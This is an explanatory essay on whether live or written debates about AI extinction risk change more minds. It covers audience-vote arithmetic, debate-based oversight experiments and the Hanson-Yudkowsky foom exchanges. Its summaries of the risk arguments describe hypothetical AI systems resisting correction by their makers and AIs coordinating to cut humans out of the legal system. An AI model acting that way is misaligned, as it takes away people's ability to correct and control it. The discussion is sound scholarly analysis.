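# Do live debates about AI extinction risk change more minds than written exchanges?

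## Debate formats and how changed minds are measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Computer scientists, company heads, philosophers and forecasters disagree about how large this risk is. They have debated it on stage, on podcasts, in typed conversations, in months-long exchanges of blog posts, and in joint research projects. In some cases, someone also recorded whether anyone changed their mind.

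It is hard to tell from such records whether live debates change more minds than written exchanges. In a live debate, people who disagree speak in real time before an audience in the room or online. In a written exchange, people argue in text, either in real time or over days or months. The two differ in medium (presence in the room, video, audio or text), usually in length and audience, and often in whether an opponent takes part at all. A stage debate draws people willing to give up an evening, while a long series of essays draws people willing to read tens of thousands of words about AI. If more listeners than readers change their minds, any of these differences could be the reason.

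A clean test would randomly assign people to watch a debate or read the same debate. No published study appears to have done this for AI risk. The evidence consists of single cases with different designs, plus experiments on other subjects.

### The extinction argument and the main replies

The best-known short statement of the worry is a single sentence, which reads in part "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The sentence gives no reasons and no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it.

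Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the worry. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, as King Midas did when his wish turned his food to gold. According to the "instrumental convergence" thesis, staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its goal unchanged help a system achieve whatever final goal it has. An AI system able to improve its own intelligence could then do so faster and faster until it far exceeded human ability. When its makers tried to correct unintended behaviour, it would have a reason to resist and the ability to succeed. Extinction could also result from misuse, for instance if a small group used AI to design a pathogen.

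*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for AI extinction risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The four main replies each give a way a premise could fail. Scientific barriers may stop AI before it becomes that powerful. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying anyone. Or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Cappelen and his co-authors see problems with each reply (a ban, for example, needs every country to give up the benefits), and they want sceptics to say which one they are relying on. This puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who may well object.

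Some critics instead call talk of extinction a distraction. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that it mainly diverts attention from the surveillance business and the concentration of computing power. Swoboda and colleagues found the general charge of distraction largely unsupported, since politicians kept acting against present harms such as deepfakes while the extinction debate grew. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. A listener who accepts the distraction argument may decide that extinction deserves less attention without thinking it any less likely, and a debate vote on whether AI is an existential threat would not measure that change.

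Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, and compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair to find where they disagree. On existential risk, about two thirds of the root disagreements (those that settling any other would not resolve) concerned causes or forecasts. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether failures would be recoverable. Each of these questions is a plausible crux, meaning its answer would change a person's view of the main issue. However, the guests were mostly not answering one another,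 and a real exchange might have resolved some differences or raised others. Language models also did the sorting, although two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments found no invented content.

### The formats

- In a stage debate of the Oxford style, speakers argue for and against a fixed resolution and the audience votes. Where the organisers poll at the start and at the end and declare the side that gained more the winner, they are using a before-and-after vote. The Munk Debate on AI in Toronto in 2023 took this form, and one forum thread afterwards bore the title *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.
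- A podcast debate is looser and often has no vote on the question. The host may be one of the parties, as in Shapira (2026), in *Will AI actually destroy humanity?*, where Liron Shapira defended three claims against a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley. The audience voted there, but on when to bring in the next challenger.
- In a moderated conversation a chair steers people who disagree and nobody wins. The organisers of *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* added a twist: after some ordinary debate, each man had to put the other's case at its strongest and attack his own.
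- An interview has a guest and a host. The host may press hard but does not defend the opposite view.
- In a typed dialogue two people write to each other in something close to real time and publish the text.
- An exchange of posts runs over days or months. Academic journals have a formal version, in which critics comment on a paper and its authors respond. *AI Survival Stories* went through such a round, with Cappelen and colleagues answering Rory Svarc, among others, on whether alignment is as hard as they had claimed.
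- An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree try to find out why, and what evidence would settle the matter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, presents it as a replacement for the published cycle of critique, reply and rejoinder.

A typed dialogue is written, like an exchange of posts, but its reply speed is closer to that of a podcast. Anyone who sorts the formats into "live" and "written" has to decide whether the medium or the reply speed matters.

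### What counts as success

Listeners or debaters may change their view of the risk. Even if nobody does, people may still come away with a better idea of what the disagreement is about.

Kahneman doubted that debaters would change their minds. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, once ran a series of experiments to settle a disagreement about attention, having agreed beforehand on what each result would mean. Whenever a result went against one of them, that person soon found a way to explain it, and neither changed their mind. Later he spent six or seven years on a joint paper with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions under which such intuition deserves trust, but their basic outlooks still differed. Counting only changed minds would miss that partial agreement. However, Kahneman is drawing on a handful of his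 own collaborations, all of which involved researchers with theories to defend. An audience member who has never published on AI has much less to lose by changing their mind.

Clearer arguments are also the hardest of these results to measure. An organiser could check whether both sides name the same cruxes afterwards, or whether each side can state the other's position in a way the other accepts, but both checks are more complicated than a show of hands.

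### Votes, probabilities and memories

A before-and-after vote is cheap and gives a result before the audience goes home. It registers a change only when somebody switches between yes and no, and it favours the side that starts with fewer supporters, because that side has fewer to lose (the underdog effect). It is also unreliable when some people vote only once. Suppose 60 of 100 people support the resolution at the start, and 44 of the 80 who remain support it at the end. Support has fallen from 60% to 55%, but this could happen without anyone changing their mind if 16 of the 20 who left early were supporters. Organisers can rule this out only by matching each person's two answers.

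Asking for a probability gives a finer reading. The usual number is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues build theirs up from the four replies, taking each in turn and asking how likely it is to hold if the earlier ones have failed:

p(doom) = (1 − barriers) × (1 − ban) × (1 − alignment) × (1 − oversight)

A person who gives each of the four replies an even chance of being right puts the risk of extinction at 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%. If a debate then persuades her that alignment has only a one in four chance of working, her estimate rises to about 9%. The debate has halved her confidence in one of the main replies, but she would very likely still vote the same way.

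The weakness of a stated probability of doom is that people attach it to different events. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years as doom, while Swoboda and colleagues propose to reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction. Unless the question specifies the event and the date, a listener's number can rise because she adopted a wider definition during the debate.

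The remaining method is to ask people afterwards, sometimes months later, whether the debate changed their view. Graham and Coppock (2020), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, give strong reasons to distrust the answers. In 2017 a pollster asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, and 29% answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock think those voters were using the question to say that they supported him anyway. Similarly, someone who was equally worried about AI before and after a debate may report that it made her more worried. People also tend to recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which hides real change. Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present view and then for the view they would hold had they never met the information. Answers in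 this format came closer to the results of randomised experiments, though respondents still sometimes guessed wrong. A later correction notice, *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, does not change the main finding that answers to the ordinary question get the direction of a change wrong far more often than answers in the recommended format.

Some problems affect all of these methods. Audiences select themselves, so their reactions may be a poor guide to other people's. Respondents may also change their answers to fit what they think the organisers want to hear, which is known as the demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this in studies with more than 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments resist it. That is some reassurance about anonymous questionnaires, but less about a show of hands in front of the speakers.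 Asking the same person twice could also distort the second answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this concern, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that they relied on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised respondents.

The most serious gap is usually the lack of a control group of comparable people who did not hear the debate. Without one, something else may have caused a change between two polls. The risk is modest when a single audience is polled in one evening, since little else happens to people in two hours, but large in a project lasting several months, because new AI systems and other news change people's views. *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research*, from a field that often has to work without controls, describes a partial remedy, which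 is to measure the same people at least five times so that each serves as their own comparison. Polls at the entrance and exit provide only two measurements and can't show whether a change lasted until the following week.

### The case for each side

Conjecture, an AI safety company most of whose staff expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, argued for live debate in *A standing offer for public debates on AI*. It claimed that public debate filters out weak arguments and forces speakers either to stay coherent or to adjust their beliefs. The company preferred live streams and gave priority to opponents with a large following. A commenter replied that such debates very rarely converge on the truth, because much that sounds good on stage fails under careful analysis. If Conjecture is right, speakers should sometimes concede points in public, which anyone can check in recordings.

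A better argument for live exchange is that an opponent can ask about an unstated premise and get an answer within seconds, which the reader of an old essay cannot do. Koçak and colleagues found that about a third of the causal premises in the podcast arguments they studied were implicit. But this advantage comes from the quick reply, which a typed dialogue also offers.

In Marginal Revolution's *When should you debate in oral public forums?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued for written debate. Third parties can check claims in the time between written replies. In speech, a charge takes longer to rebut than to make, and whoever rebuts it has to repeat it first. Cowen was writing about debates with conspiracy theorists, where the disputes are over facts. The sides on AI extinction differ mostly over forecasts and causes, and checking sources won't quickly settle whether superintelligence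 will arrive gradually. His point about rebuttal applies better, because a five-step argument takes a while to pick apart.

Writing also leaves a record that anyone can quote back at its author, which should make evasion harder. But Kahneman recalled that critics in academic controversies attacked the weakest argument in a caricature of the other side, and that people rarely conceded anything in print. He said Gerd Gigerenzer, who had published his first critique of Kahneman's work 37 years before the lecture, was still criticizing him.

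## Audience votes and debaters' beliefs in ordinary debates

Most of what is known about before-and-after votes comes from debates on subjects other than AI. Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate, has hosted hundreds of debates on public questions since 2006 (Gillespie, 2023, *Why America Needs To Be 'Open to Debate'*). Two teams of two experts argue for and against a resolution. Audience members can vote for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side whose share grows by more percentage points wins. If the For side goes from 40% to 45% and the Against side from 35% to 43%, Against wins by eight points to five, even though For still has more supporters.

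Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, reviewed 119 of these debates and concluded that people change their minds "quite a bit". Leaving out the undecided, he found an average shift of 10.3 points towards the winning side. The median was 15.3 points on science and technology, where a debate about AI would presumably belong, and 7.6 on politics. He suspects that audiences know least about science and technology and have few party positions to guide them. The winner is by definition the side that gained more, so the average shift would be above zero even if votes moved at random. But, as Drutman notes, people who switch in opposite directions cancel out, so a small net shift can hide a lot of movement.

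Comparing each person's votes before and after a debate shows how many people changed their minds. Intelligence Squared US has recorded these individual switches since 2012, and O'Connell collected the results of 88 debates in *Winning a Debate*. In a June 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the audience started at 57% for, 25% against and 18% undecided. For lost one percentage point and Against gained ten, so Against won. Yet For persuaded a larger share of both its opponents (44%, compared with 26% for Against) and the undecided (39%, compared with 33%). For lost because it had fewer people left to persuade.

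Multiplying those rates by the starting shares gives the share of the audience that made each move. About 15% went from For to Against and 11% went the other way, so roughly a quarter switched sides. Another 13% started undecided and then picked a side. Of the ten percentage points that Against gained, about six came from the undecided and four from the net movement from For.

In other debates, undecided voters accounted for more of the change. In a 2013 debate on breaking up the big banks, the undecided share of the audience fell from 46% to 13%, and both sides gained. O'Connell lists six debates in which the official loser persuaded a larger proportion of both its opponents and the undecided than the winner did. In all six, the undecided share fell by 8 to 33 percentage points, and the official winner had started with fewer supporters than the loser.

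### Why the less popular side gains

Simple arithmetic can produce this underdog effect. Suppose a share p of the audience agrees with the resolution, everyone else disagrees, and a fraction s of each side switches. The resolution loses sp supporters and gains s(1 − p), so agreement becomes

p − sp + s(1 − p) = p + s(1 − 2p)

Suppose 80 people in an audience of 100 agree with the resolution, and 10% of each side switches during the debate. Eight people leave the majority and two join it, so agreement falls to 74%. The minority wins if the vote is decided by which side gains support, although neither side argued better. Whenever both sides switch at the same rate, the side that starts with more than half the audience loses support. To stay at 80% while losing 10% of its own supporters, the majority would have to convert 40% of its opponents. If the same audience sat through three debates with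 10% of each side switching each time, agreement would fall from 80% to 74%, 69% and then 65%, whatever the merits of the resolution. The 2023 Munk Debate on AI also started with a clear majority on one side, so its vote needs caution for the same reason.

Robin Hanson, an economist who later debated the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before a voting audience, plotted 27 Intelligence Squared debates in *Why Refuse To Debate*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. The side that started behind almost always gained. He had noticed the pattern after debating his colleague Bryan Caplan, whose position started as the strong favourite and ended as a weaker one. Hanson guessed that giving a position half the time at a long, high-profile event makes the two sides seem more equally plausible. He concluded that people whose side is ahead should avoid debating if they can refuse without it being held against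 them.

Alex Tabarrok looked at the same data in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). He had expected audience opinion to follow a random walk. If the teams are equally good on average, an audience that is 30% in favour at the start should on average be 30% in favour at the end, because new information shouldn't move people in a direction they could have predicted. He considered the possibility that 10% of each group switches, which would move opinion towards an even split, but objected that the world shows no such general drift, since people have reached a consensus on some questions, such as whether the moon is made of blue cheese.

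Tabarrok thought it more likely that many of the "undecided" are lying. Their number fell in every debate, often by a lot, and he doubted that 30% of an audience could have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post added that people with unpopular views may be more inclined to hide them, which would favour the underdog. If an audience has 60 supporters and 40 opponents, but 10 of the supporters and 15 of the opponents claim at first to be undecided, the opening vote is 50 to 25. If everyone is honest at the end, the final vote is 60 to 40, and the opponents win by gaining 15 points to the supporters' 10, even though nobody has changed their mind.

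Tabarrok's objection to the arithmetic is weaker than it looks. A debate gives both sides equal time, which people who believe the moon is made of blue cheese don't get in ordinary life, and people who switch sides in a theatre may switch back the following week. His suspicion about the undecided is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't fit the safe-spaces debate very well. A quarter of that audience openly switched from one side to the other, and slightly more of the undecided joined the majority than the minority.

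Caplan complains that people may interpret the resolution differently in the two votes. In 2013 he argued at Intelligence Squared for the resolution "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". He reported in *Debate Results*, on the blog Bet On It, that his side started well ahead but lost 4 points while the other side gained 28. Writing at Econlib (2013), he claimed that many people had first voted "metaphorically", to show that they were pro-immigration by ordinary American standards, and that the debate merely got them to read the resolution literally. His only striking evidence was that his own teammate, Vivek Wadhwa, fitted this description. Ron Unz, who spoke for the other side, thought the audience had seldom heard the case against open borders because the major media leave it out, according to a newsletter that Caplan quoted at Econlib. The vote totals are compatible with both Unz's explanation,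 in which people changed their minds about the issue, and Caplan's, in which they mostly didn't.

Caplan admitted that he risked sounding like a sore loser when he criticized before-and-after votes, but he still called the method "deeply flawed" after winning one (Econlib, 2020). Someone who defends a position that nobody holds at the start cannot lose. He also suspected that audiences vote for speakers whose points are new to them and immediately sound good.

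Better polling could separate these explanations:

- If equal proportions of each side switch, matched votes will show it. If the undecided are hiding their views, an anonymous question about which way they lean should reveal most of the later "change" in advance.
- Organisers could explain the resolution in neutral terms before the first vote. On Caplan's account, much of the swing should then disappear.
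- They could vary how much time each side gets, which should matter if Hanson is right about equal airtime.
- A second poll some weeks later, as another commenter on Hanson's post suggested, would show whether people had really changed their views or were just remembering whichever arguments they had heard last.

The available data suggest that the arithmetic is only part of the explanation, since it applies equally to popular and unpopular resolutions. O'Connell found that Against won six of the seven debates in which For began with at least 60%, but he saw no such pattern when Against began far ahead. This fits Caplan's account rather well, because a resolution that sounds appealing attracts weak support that a close reading can remove. But seven debates are very few, and O'Connell saw no obvious bias when a side began with between 20% and 50%, as most did. Drutman found the underdog effect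 strongest on science and technology and much weaker on politics and economics, where a popular position was as likely to gain as to lose.

### Televised election debates

Intelligence Squared polls its audience minutes after the speakers finish, but research on election debates can follow people for longer. Le Pennec and Pons (2022), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. Interviewers asked new people each day how they intended to vote, then asked the same people after the election how they had voted. Of those first interviewed two months before an election, 71% gave the same answer both times, and this share rose by 17 percentage points as election day approached.

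Le Pennec and Pons studied 56 televised debates and found no sign that they helped people settle on a candidate. Voting intentions stated just after a debate matched the final vote no more often than those stated just before, even among people who said they had watched. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than half a percentage point. They counted anyone who settled on a candidate, whichever one it was, so they would also have detected shifts toward different candidates that cancelled out in the totals.

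This is hard to reconcile with the ten-point swings at Intelligence Squared unless the swings fade or debates change more minds on some topics than on others, and both are likely. Le Pennec and Pons cite a laboratory experiment in which 145 people watched the last US presidential debate of 2004 and rated the candidates very differently immediately afterwards. Their own surveys measured voting intentions one to three days after a debate, and they infer that its effects quickly disappear. Voters also usually know a lot about the main parties before a debate starts. In poorer democracies, where people have less political information, experiments have found that candidate debates substantially affect votes. AI extinction is a newer question than which party to vote for, so a debate about it might have more effect than one between presidential candidates, but it is unclear how long that effect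 would last.

### What debating does to the debaters

Debaters usually choose the side they already believe, so it is hard to tell how debating itself affects their beliefs. University debating competitions avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, two in person and two online. Debaters learned their motion and side, prepared for 15 minutes, answered a survey, debated for about an hour and then answered another survey.

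The researchers measured belief in several ways. Debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side's case. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated the probability that their motion's supporters would win most of the other debates held at the same time, and they divided money between charities.

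Accurate answers to the probability questions paid better. A debater who reported r percent won a cash prize with probability

1 − (R − r/100)²

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who says 70% has a 91% chance of the prize if the statement is true and a 51% chance if it is false. Under this rule people do best by reporting what they really believe.

Debaters assigned to opposite sides had held the same beliefs before the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion rated facts that favoured it as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms. The two groups' donations did not clearly differ at that stage. The differences in belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is well below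 what laboratory studies had found, but these debaters were experienced and knew that their sides had been assigned at random. When Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for some questions from 5 to 50 euros, they found no clear reduction in the bias.

An hour of hearing the other side did little to close the gap between debaters. The gap in factual beliefs shrank from about 7 points to 5. The gap in confidence, which the researchers measured both before and after debates only at the online competitions, grew from about 7 points to 8. Neither change was statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, but it could have missed a smaller convergence. The debaters had been listening, since those online could name 3.5 arguments for the opposing side afterwards, up from 2.8. The next day, 80% of the gap in factual beliefs that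 remained after the debate was still there.

One disagreement did shrink. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed by 4.6 points on facts that favoured their politics before the debates, and by only 1.4 afterwards. Many of them had just argued against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persists when people have to keep defending it. In a public debate about AI, an expert usually defends a view she already holds and may have defended for years, so both her existing view and the need to defend it contribute to disagreement. It would be unsurprising if she left the stage with her view unchanged, and this would tell us little about how the debate affected the audience.

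### Whether two advocates help judges find the right answer

A debate may move its audience toward the wrong answer. Nobody can yet check whether people are right about AI extinction, but experimenters can test whether hearing two opposed advocates helps people judge correctly on questions with known answers. Much of this research is instead meant to find out whether making two AI systems argue would let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

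Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. In each debate, two debaters who had read the story argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and both could quote short passages. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. In other sessions, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with one adviser (p = 0.04). Dishonest advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, often because the judges never saw the decisive passage, which an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

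The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced the single adviser partway through the project and the group of debaters changed over time. When GPT-4, a language model from 2023, argued instead, judges did no better with two debaters than with one adviser. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found the advantage with AI debaters as well. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of sessions with a single adviser.

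The judges of the science-fiction questions started with no opinion, unlike most people who come to a debate about AI. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard two AI debaters, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard one AI adviser. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one abandoned it about half the time. Most of debate's advantage was among people with mainstream views. Sceptics improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats could have been due to chance.

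Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics, such as the safety of mirror life. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve with a single adviser. The judges in the debate condition had started with lower accuracy, so random switching would have raised it towards 50%, just as it raises support for a minority position in an audience vote. Random switching could not have raised accuracy above 50%, which suggests that the better arguments also contributed, although the final figure is not much better than guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain, from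 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

The advocates in all of these experiments wrote their arguments, so the results are evidence that having an opponent helps, but not that speech does. The experiments also compare debate with an unusually bad alternative, an adviser who has to defend a wrong answer half the time. An essay by a sincere author may serve readers better than such an adviser would. Even in writing, an opponent doesn't always help. Carro and colleagues cite early experiments in which short debates did not make judges more accurate.

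## Hanson and Yudkowsky, in writing in 2008 and on stage in 2011

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the same question in blog posts in 2008 and in front of an audience in 2011. This is the closest thing to a matched comparison of written and live debate about AI risk, but the two exchanges differed in more than format. The live debate came second, so both men arrived with rehearsed arguments. It also lasted only 90 minutes, while the posts fill hundreds of pages.

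Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the first group to build a self-improving AI would quickly control much of the world. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI able to improve its own design. Each improvement would help it find the next, and an AI nobody had noticed could become too powerful to stop within weeks, a process known as "foom". Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, perhaps very fast, but he thought many firms would contribute improvements and copy each other's, so no single firm would get far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both debates, along with a summary by Kaj Sotala. According to Sotala, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

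Whether one AI project will pull ahead of the rest is a narrower question than whether AI will cause extinction. If one AI had no rivals, the outcome would depend on its goals, which is why Yudkowsky worried about that scenario. But someone could agree with Hanson that no project will pull ahead and still expect AI systems as a group to wipe out humanity.

### The posts of 2008

Hanson says the exchange ran from June to December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Yudkowsky. The e-book of the exchange starts with a post from 12 November and contains 55 posts before its postscript, 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests. These posts, along with comments in which the two men answered each other, fill more than 400 pages.

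Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools would improve one another so quickly that it could take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s and used its own tools to make better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and asked why AI should be different.

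Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's improvements did too little to help his team find further improvements. If a team makes one part of its work 50% better, but that part accounts for only 5% of its performance, overall performance rises by 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the part accounts for half of performance, the gain is 25%. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste text, but he couldn't improve the brains that thought of the sentences. An AI that rewrote its own code could improve the part of itself that does the thinking.

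He illustrated the difference with interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest each year has received

y = m·t

after t years. Someone who reinvests it has a sum that grows in proportion to itself:

dy/dt = m·y, so y = e^(mt)

Yudkowsky also sketched a civilisation of digital minds running on computers that they design themselves. He suggested that if computing power y would grow as e^t with human researchers, it might follow dy/dt = e^y once the researchers speed up along with their computers. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), grows without limit as t approaches C, although he did not claim that growth would literally become infinite. Hanson objected that anyone can get runaway growth on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. Real economies contain many such loops and usually still grow at a steady exponential rate.

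By 7 December Hanson had narrowed the dispute to how much an AI's ability depends on its architecture (its basic design) and how much on its content (its accumulated knowledge and small components). If content matters most, projects that share will beat someone working alone. Even twenty design insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough.

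Hanson and Yudkowsky each made small but real concessions. When Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had misused the word "unfriendly", Hanson reworded his post. Hanson also added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to a list of factors that let one competitor dominate, and Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor listed. Yudkowsky also corrected a growth figure he had attributed to Hanson, and admitted that Hanson had a strong point in warning against "unvetted abstractions", meaning concepts that no community of specialists had tested on real problems.

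That warning was also the point at which they could no longer answer each other. Yudkowsky's whole argument was about minds with new designs. Nobody had any experience of such minds, so he said Hanson's rule left him little to talk about. They discussed asking a third person, and Hanson suggested his colleague Garett Jones, an economist who studies intelligence and growth. He offered to pass on Jones's reply by email. It would have been hard to consult Jones during a stage debate.

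Slow replies did not prevent caricature either. On 9 December Hanson retold Yudkowsky's view as a saga in which a few geniuses create a god, and Yudkowsky protested that this did not represent his views "even poorly". By then both were tired. Hanson wrote that the discussion had taken more time than he could spare, and Yudkowsky wrote that he felt "burned" and doubted they would finish.

They also disagreed about what would happen to people if no single AI pulled ahead. Yudkowsky thought that AIs would easily coordinate to cut humans out of the legal system, because humans would be slow, defenceless and useless to them. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not endanger those rights by exterminating anyone. This was the closest the posts came to the question of extinction, and neither man changed the other's mind.

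### Ninety minutes at Jane Street

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011 at a private event at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Each spoke for about five minutes, then they questioned each other freely and took questions from the audience. Hanson remembered the resolution as "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world", compared with the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky admitted that he had forgotten the exact wording. He offered "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized" as shorthand for the two sides, Hanson objected that there was a middle ground, and the moderator gave his own paraphrase. The audience then cast its first vote. Caplan's complaint that people may read a resolution differently in the two votes applies here too.

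Face to face, each man could press the other on weak points. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he seemed to switch between saying that no AI could be vastly better than a human brain and saying that many teams would build such an AI together. An audience member got even further with a few short questions. He got both men to agree that, other things being equal, the faster an AI goes from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability, the likelier it is that one group will get ahead. He then used this to explain why they kept arguing about the number of insights, since many small ones take longer to accumulate. Hanson added that small insights also leak to competitors along the way.

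In response to another questioner's thought experiment, Hanson volunteered a scenario that fitted Yudkowsky's fears. He expected AI to come from scanning human brains and simulating them on computers. Such a simulation would be useless until it worked, when it would become as capable as a person. If computers were already cheap by then, the first team to succeed could quickly make a great many copies. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

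The exchange about chimpanzees shows that quick replies let debaters press each other but can leave a question without a full answer. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, so a small change in design must have made a huge difference. Hanson attributed the difference to culture and social skills. When Yudkowsky asked why nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist, Hanson said that most animals can't be domesticated. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, and Hanson replied that many laboratory jobs don't need much intelligence. Yudkowsky joked that they could be journal editors, a man called out that his wife was one, and the debaters moved on. Hanson gave a fuller answer in a blog post a few days later, arguing that people with low IQs can't do top scientific work either, yet nobody concludes that their brains have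 a different architecture.

Factual disputes went worse on stage. Hanson claimed that most senior AI researchers thought a foom very unlikely, and Yudkowsky said he would like to see the poll. Hanson cited a white paper from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and then they both tried to remember who had been on the panel. In writing, either could have looked this up and linked to the source.

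### Why the vote has no winner

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the resolution, which Yudkowsky defended, and 40 voted against it. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific" but announced that the side against had won, because it had lost seven votes and the other side had lost thirteen.

Both sides lost votes, twenty in total. The margin changed by only six, from five votes behind to one ahead. The moderator said that many more people were undecided than before, but he gave no figure. In the LessWrong thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one commenter doubted that anyone could name a winner when so many votes had disappeared. Another, who had checked the recording, pointed out the increase in undecided listeners.

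Chance could easily have produced this result. If twenty of the original 85 voters had dropped out at random and nobody else had changed their vote, Yudkowsky's side would have lost 13 or more votes about one time in six. The moderator collected the second ballots while the questions were still going on, so some people may not have handed one in. The closing statements came after that and could not have affected the vote. People had signed their first ballots, which might have made it possible to match each person's two votes, but the moderator announced only totals.

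Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and wrote that the result probably said little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates. But the underdog effect can't explain much here, because the audience was split 53% to 47%. Even if a quarter of each side had switched, the larger side would have had a net loss of only about one and a half percentage points.

The rise in undecided listeners may be the more interesting result. If all twenty missing voters became undecided, nearly a quarter of those who arrived with an opinion gave it up. One LessWrong commenter thought many people had heard the other side's arguments for the first time and sensibly moved towards 50/50. Hanson said on stage that people should be undecided. Under a winner-takes-all count, both speakers lose when listeners become undecided, although that is what one would hope for if the evidence is weak. Nobody polled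 the readers in 2008, so the vote can't show which medium changed more minds.

### What carried over to the stage

Both debates were mainly about architecture versus content, the comparison with chimpanzees, and whether firms can keep their discoveries secret. On stage, Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is a good city because of thousands of small things rather than its layout. Yudkowsky preferred to compare intelligence to a car, a machine with a design and a function.

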